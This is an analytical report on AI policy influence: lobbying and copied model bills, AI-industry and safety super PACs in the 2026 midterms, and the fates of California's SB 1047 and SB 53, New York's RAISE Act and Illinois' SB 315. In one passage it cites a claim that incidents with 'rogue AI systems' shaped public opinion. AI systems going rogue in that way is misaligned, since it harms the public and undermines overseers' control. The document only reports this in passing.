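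In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) tested these matches by comparing 1,804 state and federal bills with model bills from Workday, ALEC and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. This joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) covered bills about AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The researchers split each document into sentences, ignored those of fewer than ten words, and measured how many characters they would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into another. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences were at least 80 percent similar to a sentence in the bill.

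| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The results mostly confirm The Record's list, except that Connecticut's bill was below the threshold and a bill from Oklahoma was above it. The Communications Workers of America (2026), a union with its own model bill, counts "Workday bills" in at least 11 states, but it seems to use a looser definition. Pham and colleagues also cut long bills down to the passages around their AI keywords, so they may have missed some copying. Even with a generous allowance for undercounting, these three templates account for a tiny share of AI bills, and the civil rights group's template was copied more often than Workday's.

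Workday couldn't control what happened to its text, either. In 2024, it endorsed California's AB 2930, which its staff had helped to develop. Pluribus News reported that the company downgraded its position to "support if amended" after the bill was changed. In 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 2930, proposed a new bill on automated decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce's letter *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) opposed it on behalf of businesses across the economy. TechNet, a trade association that had worked on privacy bills in at least ten states, posted the letter on its website.

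Few of these bills have become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that states enacted about 9 percent of the AI bills it tracked that year, and that most of the enacted bills dealt with government use or investment. Broad bills on automated decisions stalled. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed one that drew on the working group's model, so a network of friendly legislators was not enough to make it law.

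### Chatbot laws in 2026

Companies have had more success with chatbot bills. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but they gave victims less scope to sue and limited when the rules for children would apply. Every bill except Georgia's also exempted chatbots built into another service, which could cover some of the most popular ones, including Google's and Meta's.

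Legislators often copy a neighbour, so the bills' resemblance to Oregon's law is weak evidence of lobbying. Their similar exemptions are stronger evidence, because Oregon's law didn't contain them. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. An executive at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said that he hadn't seen any model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. That could be true, and it would still explain the similar exemptions, because a company that asks for the same exemption in every state can get similar bills without circulating a template.

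NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry was heavily involved in drafting many of the state bills, and that some had already become law with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots. The same companies also lobby on both privacy and AI. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that Google spent more on lobbying in California in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, and that its targets included AI regulation and an earlier version of a browser privacy bill.

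### Studies of AI companies' tactics

The best-known attempt to classify how AI companies influence policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves an industry at the public's expense. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems governments take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

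These figures show what worries experts, not how often companies use each tactic or whether it works, and an expert who has read about tobacco will probably look for funded research. But if the experts are right, companies gain much of their influence before anyone has drafted a bill, when a friendly committee chair would be of limited use.

Later work has looked beyond lobbying. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' own safety evaluations and benchmarks can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn for help to the dominant companies, which have it. This can happen without a lobbying playbook or an old friendship, and it is close to what Marsden described in Virginia.

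### Model bills for safety, and the tobacco comparison

Groups that want stricter rules use many of the same methods. The ACLU endorsed a bill in Congress based on the Lawyers' Committee's model bill. In January 2026, three consumer and children's groups published a template for a chatbot bill. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) says the template reuses wording from existing laws and bills wherever possible. States also copy advice for schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found phrases from a template by the education initiative TeachAI in the guidance of West Virginia and Utah.

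Any objection to copying in itself applies to both the companies and the consumer groups. A better complaint is that companies can afford lobbyists in 31 states and that their drafts are often confidential, while the consumer groups publish theirs with the authors' names on the cover. Legislators can check a published template for loopholes or ask its critics to.

Comparisons with tobacco can also lead people to assume bad motives without evidence. Cigarette makers knew their product killed people and publicly denied it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that we should expect much the same from social media and AI companies, and that industry manipulation of research is already well underway. Yet in 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No cigarette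 company gave a similar warning about lung cancer. A company can still warn about a danger in general and lobby against a particular rule, for good reasons or bad ones. We know the tobacco companies' reasons because courts made them hand over their memos. Nobody outside the AI companies has a comparable archive, so people who say the AI industry is acting in bad faith are mostly inferring it from tactics that an honest company might also use.

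## The crypto industry's election strategy, used for AI in 2026

An election spending strategy can also move from one industry to another, and it doesn't depend on whom a lobbyist knows. In 2024, cryptocurrency companies, which deal in digital money that works without a central bank, used a super PAC called Fairshake to make politicians wary of regulating them. A year later, investors and executives with a stake in AI launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, which used much the same method in the 2026 midterm elections. Comparing the two cases shows how well a method that seemed to work for crypto worked for AI.

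### Fairshake's method

Fairshake raised a very large sum early. It used the money to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and to reward allies, or possible allies, in both parties, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an article in The Intercept. Some of the punishment came in primaries, as when Fairshake spent about $10 million in early 2024 against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. Primaries suit such spending because few people vote and party labels don't help them choose. In a safe seat, whoever wins the dominant party's primary is almost certain to be elected.

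The advertisements against Porter didn't mention crypto. Most voters had no strong views on it, so attacking a candidate's character was likely to work better. CNBC reported in November 2024 that the industry's $245 million campaign operation had paid for advertisements about subjects other than crypto.

The largest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The message was meant for other politicians. If they believed it, they would avoid the subject, and Fairshake wouldn't have to spend money against them.

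It wasn't clear, though, that Brown lost because of Fairshake's money. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day, which would have made reelection hard for any Democratic senator there.

### What Leading the Future took over

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in donations and pledges. It wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Like Fairshake, it ran one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

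Some of the same donors funded both groups, which is the best evidence that the method was copied. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest funders, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. The investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, also gave to both. Conway broke with Fairshake in 2024 over its spending against Brown, and by October 2026 his spokesman was saying that he regretted giving to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, think the new group repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves.

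The other large donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. He then withdrew a second gift of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the group.

Leading the Future's finances are hard to follow from outside. By mid-October 2026, the super PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million on races and had over $20 million left, which together is much less than they had raised. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which may account for some of the difference. A watchdog group alleges that routing money this way breaks federal disclosure rules.

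### The primary campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's version of the Porter campaign was its attempt to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

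Porter had no comparable group spending on her side over crypto, but Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards on AI, spent about $15 million to support Bores. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks' spending on the race, $21.3 million, or about 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

Bores came second to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, in a crowded race (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). The result is weak evidence of what the attacks achieved. Bores had strong opponents and might have lost without the attacks, and he lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

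The result was poor for Leading the Future even if its advertisements did cost Bores the seat, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed what he called "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### Safe seats and contested seats in November

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the election, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, much of it on candidates who were expected to win. By late September it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

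According to the writer Molly White's tracker, *Election results*, $92.4 million of the crypto and AI industries' combined $112 million in general-election money went to competitive races. But the crypto industry spent about $64 million in Ohio alone, so the combined total is weak evidence of what the AI groups did.

Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won. Estimates of the spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, depending on the tracker and which payments it includes. The network's Republican candidates in two close House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

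*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, uses federal filings and press reports to list each network's notable results. The table sorts these results by party and leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Moskowitz | None |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None | Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
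| Public First, Democrats | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | None |
| Public First, Republicans | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the candidate's backers do. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, won, and Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First, lost.

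Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026 and won control of Congress. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the result to voters rejecting Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. The national swing can't explain why Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won his race for a San Francisco House seat, because his opponent was also a Democrat. But one race with a well-known candidate doesn't prove much about the effect of money.

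### What the super PACs said about the results

Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92 percent. Molly White checked the claim in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), published on 13 November, after most of the close races had been called. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 84 of 92 in total. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending went to the losing side.

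A win rate like this is almost guaranteed. A super PAC that backed those 74 favourites and picked a side in each of the 18 close races by tossing a coin would expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90 percent, without changing any votes. If it lost all 18 close races, it could still advertise a success rate of 80 percent. The rate also gives a $150,000 gift to a safe incumbent the same weight as a campaign costing tens of millions.

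Winning 10 of 18 close races isn't impressive either, since someone tossing coins would do at least that well about four times in ten. Even a much better record would be hard to interpret, because a super PAC chooses which close races to enter and may prefer the ones its candidate is beginning to win. To estimate the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates who didn't.

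Fairshake used the same statistic after 2024, claiming a 91 percent win rate. White found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed that year by Stand With Crypto, a group linked to Coinbase, had been given at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

Ohio offers a more direct comparison, because Brown ran again in 2026 for the state's other Senate seat. Crypto groups spent far more against him than in 2024, and he still won. Both results matched the national trend, which favored Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. The spending may have lost him some votes both times, but the 2024 defeat that gave Fairshake its reputation now looks more like the result of a national swing.

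Leading the Future didn't claim victory. It said it was committed for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Its opponents were less restrained. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." But four of the five Republicans it backed in Gage's list lost. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted 10 candidates between them, including the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, who was on both lists. All 10 lost. Nine were Republicans running in a Democratic year, which makes their losses easier to explain than that of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. These win rates deserve the same suspicion as Fairshake's.

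### The money on the other side

Spending in favour of regulation is the clearest difference from 2024. *AI safety money floods into political races*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. Gage's post-election figures are $44.4 million for the safety side and $27.9 million for the side that favours light regulation. The two counts cover different groups, and other trackers give different totals, but they all show that the safety side spent a lot.

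Some of this money is a response to crypto's election spending in 2024. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Axios that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when in his view crypto money had too much influence on most candidates' positions. Researchers at OpenAI and at the safety organisation Redwood Research also gave. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and a sister nonprofit.

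The safety side also has an industry donor. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't be used on elections, Sledge reports, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PAC side. The restricted gift can still pay for staff and policy advertising, which may leave the network more of its other money for campaigns. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the companies and executives that gave a combined $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the election, so not all of that sum is money against regulation.

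This spending weakens the threat that made Fairshake's method work. In 2024, a politician who angered the crypto industry could expect an expensive attack and little help, but one who angers Leading the Future might get a supporting campaign larger than the attack. The safety groups don't always agree about whom to support. Guardrails Alliance opposes some Democrats, and other Democrats complain that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

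### Public attention and data centres

Fairshake benefited because few voters cared about crypto, so politicians could give the industry what it wanted without upsetting many constituents. By 2026, voters did care about AI, partly because companies were building AI data centres near people's homes. A Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed having one built in their area.

On election day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show that most voters were thinking about the safety of advanced models. People may oppose a local data centre because they worry about electricity bills, water or noise. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026)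 still credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win key races.

An industry in this position can still run advertisements about something else, but its opponents have good reason to bring AI up, as Andrews did in South Carolina with a nickname. Some groups on the industry's side also talked about AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours the industry, ran an advertisement in Kansas to promote AI and warn that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost his seat.

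Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI systems that nobody asked for. Hashim and Irwin similarly argue that a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and the public reaction, made Leading the Future's position on state laws untenable. Both explanations are plausible, but neither separates dislike of AI from dislike of the party in power.

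### Effects on sitting legislators

Fairshake sought to win elections, but its larger purpose was to influence people already in office, who might drop a bill or keep quiet about one for fear of being the next target. A super PAC could lose every close race and still influence officeholders this way, so its win rate would not measure that influence.

The threat may have worked for the crypto industry. In July 2025, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar, and many Democrats voted for it. Some of them may have feared Fairshake and others may have thought some rules were better than none, and their votes are consistent with both motives.

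White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the crypto groups, since so much of their money backed losers. The campaign evidence on AI is similar. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found after the June primaries that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The group may have hoped to win him over, but other legislators could see that backing a strict bill didn't rule out its help.

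The threat may remain, though. Most members of Congress hold safe seats, so they worry more about a primary than about November. Leading the Future's one prominent success was in a primary in a safe seat, and a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may still be worried, even though a candidate with similar views won. The group also has over $20 million left, and many winning candidates have reason to be grateful to it. Super PACs were active in state races too, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), and a much smaller sum could worry a state legislator.

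The best test would follow individual legislators. If the threat worked, those facing a difficult primary should have become less willing to sponsor AI safety bills after August 2025 than colleagues who had little to fear. The gap should have been wider where nobody was likely to spend money defending the threatened legislators. The test would still miss legislators who were never going to announce a position, and bills that someone decided not to write.

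## State AI safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

When Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores before the June 2026 primary, the bill he had co-written was already law in New York. California had a similar law, and the Illinois legislature had just passed a similar bill. Lobbyists had worked on all three in committee rooms and governors' offices, after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill. The four bills are test cases for the predictions about contacts, expertise and outside politics.

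### SB 1047 and the people who lobbied on it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Part of the idea came from someone with no lobbying experience. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a friend of its author agreed to explain the risks of AI to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later, she heard that he was looking for ways to help.

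The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Pluribus News reported that developers would have had to test them before and after release and be able to shut them down completely. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Wiener's first version would also have created a state office for advanced models and made it perjury to lie about a model's safety.

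The law firm Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk, Anthropic and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times* among the bill's supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi among its opponents. Google and Microsoft also lobbied against it, according to KQED, and OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring.

California's lobbying filings show how much clients paid and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that Meta and Google spent nearly $800,000 between January and June 2024. That money paid for work on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters.

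The table uses *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (California Secretary of State, 2023), which gives a better idea of whom the two sides employed. Its preface dates from August 2023, six months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the table shows which firms these organisations already had but can't show which firms worked on the bill.

| Organisation and its side on SB 1047 | Outside firm | Lobbyists | Clients | Some of the firm's other clients |
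|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, against | Axiom Advisors | 8 | 37 | Nestlé, the National Football League, Marathon Petroleum |
| Andreessen Horowitz, against | Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | 5 | 27 | Royal Caribbean, a water district, fitness clubs |
| Google, against | KP Public Affairs | 13 | Over 70 | State Farm, coin laundries, ski resorts |
| Google, against | Kate Bell Strategies | 1 | 22 | Chick-fil-A, American Airlines, H&R Block |
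| Chamber of Progress, against | Leah Barros | 1 | 8 | Hospitals, power producers, Planned Parenthood |
| Economic Security Project Action, for | KBH Advocacy | 1 | 4 | Home-care workers, adult day centres |

At a firm with 13 lobbyists, one person might handle all the technology clients, so the number of clients doesn't prove that anyone there is a generalist. But three of these firms have only one lobbyist, and each of those lobbyists works on several unrelated subjects. One of them represented a group whose California branch co-sponsored SB 1047, so the bill's supporters also employed a generalist.

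Axiom comes closest to the well-connected firm that critics of lobbying have in mind. Jason Kinney, one of its founders, was a legislator's spokesman in 1997 and went on to work for the state Senate, the governor's office and in political consulting, according to Capitol Weekly. He is a friend of Governor Gavin Newsom, who went to his birthday dinner during the pandemic. Another Axiom lobbyist, Autumn Burke, served in the Assembly until 2022. Axiom earned $2.33 million in the second quarter of 2024, the third-highest total among Sacramento lobbying firms, according to Capitol Weekly. But Meta had hired Axiom before SB 1047 existed, and a company of Meta's size would probably want such a firm whatever bills were pending.

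Lobbying registrations can be misleading. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) appears with many other investment firms in *Lobbyist Employers* (2023), a list kept by the FPPC, California's political ethics regulator. Fortune (2023) explains that people who seek money from the state's public pension funds must register as lobbyists. The firm's head of investor relations had registered for this reason, which had nothing to do with AI.

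### The August amendments and the veto

Both sides put their case to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in the summer of 2024. The committee rules on hundreds of bills in a single sitting and explains little, which favors lobbyists with the right contacts. In July, Anthropic sent a letter offering support for the bill in return for specific changes. On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, to oppose it (NVCA, 2024).

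On 15 August, Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's requests. The amendments removed the new state office, the perjury penalty and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic, which knew how to build the models, got its changes, and the investors who simply opposed the bill did not. This is weaker evidence for the value of expertise than it looks, because Anthropic mostly asked for changes to enforcement and liability that any regulated company would want. The bill's sponsor also had more reason to bargain with Anthropic, which might endorse the bill, than with investors who wanted to kill it.

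The investors mostly campaigned in public. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, made the same case in an interview published by a16z. The interview wrongly described the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations per second, when it was the total number of operations used in training. The mistake doesn't seem to have hurt the campaign, which *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) called a "winning crusade".

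Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Crowell, Newsom praised the bill's aims but said that it lacked an empirical analysis of AI systems and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He also objected that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models, so that objection either mattered little to him or stopped mattering once the duties were lighter.

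Contacts may well have influenced the veto, but the best-connected opponents weren't contract lobbyists. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an angry opinion piece, blames members of Congress, the investor Ron Conway and other Democratic donors. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) describes the Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff as a close friend of Newsom. In an interview with Benioff that month, Newsom said California dominated AI and he didn't want to lose its competitiveness. Newsom didn't need a lobbyist to learn the technology industry's views, because he could hear them directly from people such as Benioff and Pelosi.

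Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, a bill from the same year on discrimination by automated systems, faced lobbying from the same four technology companies. KQED reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment and that she then withdrew it. SB 1047 had far more publicity and reached the governor's desk. The contrast fits the idea that lobbyists do best where few people are watching, although AB 2930 also threatened many more kinds of business and so drew more opponents.

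### SB 53 and the governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on advanced AI. Its leaders were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents, was a lead investor in her startup. It is hard to say whether her influence came from her expertise or from that tie.

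Wiener waited for the group's advice. When the Senate passed SB 53 in May 2025, the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The experts' final report, in June, favoured public disclosure of safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation of models. In July, Wiener rewrote the bill along those lines, adding most of what became the country's first AI safety law.

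An Assembly committee amended the bill again that month. The new version required developers to publish the thresholds at which a model's abilities would count as dangerous, and it exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the amended bill required them only to disclose whether they could.

The last changes to the bill, on 5 September, removed the requirement for independent audits and limited the heaviest duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, this made OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation look even weaker. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September.

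Transformer cites a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, as the theory about contacts would predict in a state that Democrats control. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom to argue that companies that met federal standards shouldn't have to meet California's as well. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* points out that this was an odd request to make of a state governor. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway.

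The final text contains some evidence for each view. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the kind of technical wording that specialists supply, but it had already appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden and in Wiener's SB 1047. The bill's main ideas, the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, came from the governor's experts. The same experts had favoured independent evaluation, but their support didn't save the audit requirement, which companies disliked and which was dropped a week before the Assembly voted.

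The timing of that deletion suggests lobbying, but Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, and he may have dropped the audits to avoid losing another, without any pressure from lobbyists.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. This ban was stricter than anything in SB 53, because it would have let the state call a model too dangerous to release.

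Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, so for six months opponents had to persuade only her. The version she agreed to sign in December dropped the ban and cut the fines. In return, legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The private negotiation with Governor Hochul after the vote closely fits the theory about contacts, but she was asking for California's law, which anyone could read. A generalist who knew nothing about AI could have suggested it in one phone call, and she could equally have thought of it herself. Lobbying would be the likelier explanation if the new text had contained an unusual exemption that suited one company, as the 2026 chatbot bills did.

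### The 2026 Illinois bills

Illinois began with two rival bills on AI catastrophes, each backed by a leading AI company. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. It would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). PPC Land reports that the protection would have applied when a model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI publicly backed the bill in April.

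Under ordinary negligence law, a victim can win by showing that a company was careless. SB 3444 would have required proof that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, which is much harder to show. So a careless developer that met the bill's other conditions could have avoided paying for a disaster.

Anthropic supported SB 3261. The bill would have required developers to publish a plan for safety and child protection, and would have set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people (Fortune, 2026). It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

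Neither bill became the state's AI safety law. OpenAI's bill never left the Senate, which sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after it missed its deadlines (BillTrack50, 2026). Five days later, the House voted 110–0 for a different bill, SB 315, which the Senate had passed 52–5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

SB 315 followed the California and New York laws and added audits. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it throughout, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes OpenAI's support as a sudden change of position. OpenAI now called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that a few states with matching laws could set a standard for the whole country.

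Reporters saw lobbying by people who each work for a single organisation. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state government relations, praised the bill in a statement. Ninia Linero of the trade association TechNet told a committee on 20 May that the audits would force private companies to make highly subjective judgments, because no national standards existed. Secure AI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, defended the audits.

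Legislators kept the audits but clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit had to cover and how auditors should protect trade secrets. These changes addressed concerns raised by Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators also delayed the audits until 2028 and added that the act itself gives private citizens no right to sue. That provision protects developers much less than SB 3444 would have, because victims can still bring an ordinary negligence case.

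| Fight | What the text first required | Late change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety tests, ability to shut models down, a new state office | Committee cut the office and weakened enforcement, August 2024 | Veto |
| SB 53 | Whistleblower protection; from July 2025, published safety plans, incident reports and audits | Audits dropped and smaller companies spared, September 2025 | Law without audits |
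| RAISE Act | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Governor's rewrite, December 2025 | Law without the ban |
| Illinois | Protection from lawsuits (SB 3444); safety plans and child protection (SB 3261); safety plans and audits (SB 315) | Audits clarified and delayed, May 2026 | SB 315 became law with audits |

Of the three states, Illinois fits worst with the theory that contacts decide how AI is regulated. On that theory, a well-funded company should be able to hire all the contacts it needs there. OpenAI had a majority-party senator to sponsor its bill, yet got nothing from it. Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass because it was so lenient. One reading is that contacts can improve a bill that legislators already want but can't get them to pass one that embarrasses them.

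Expertise had more influence, since legislators fixed real problems with the audits. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said lawmakers had looked into whether qualified auditors existed and found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the job. A lobbyist with contacts but no knowledge has little to offer on a factual question like this, and the legislators seem to have answered it mostly through their own staff and working group.

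### Governors, departing companies and public opinion

Each governor's own views could explain much of the record without any lobbying. Newsom had resisted restrictions on technology before, when he opposed a bill on self-driving trucks. His administration told The Lever, in an article republished by 404 Media, that it wanted to keep encouraging innovation and jobs. Workers, an important group for any Democrat, wanted the bill, so his opposition suggests a settled preference. But technology companies lobbied on that bill too, so lobbying could also explain his opposition.

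Political ambition could explain either a veto or a signature, so it isn't much help in understanding the governors' decisions. Many people expected Newsom to run for president, which gave him reason to keep wealthy donors friendly in 2024 and also to have an AI law to his name by 2025. Hochul and Pritzker both faced re-election in November 2026.

If states weaken their AI laws for fear of losing companies, those with the most AI companies should pass the weakest laws. The three states fit this prediction reasonably well. In California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, the governor vetoed a strict bill and the state dropped audits from the next one. Illinois, which has no leading developer, kept audits. New York is in between, with a large technology industry but few leading AI developers. Its legislature passed a strict bill that the governor softened. Three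 states are too few to establish a pattern, but the number of AI jobs at stake predicts these results at least as well as anything known about the lobbyists.

The threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded, because SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in the state. A company that moved its head office to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

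Federal threats to state AI laws became more serious in 2025, and in December President Trump signed an order against such laws, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Matching California's law made it easier for the two states to defend their approach together, so Hochul had a reason to want the same text even if no lobbyist had asked for it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as part of a similar effort to build a national framework out of state laws while Congress did nothing.

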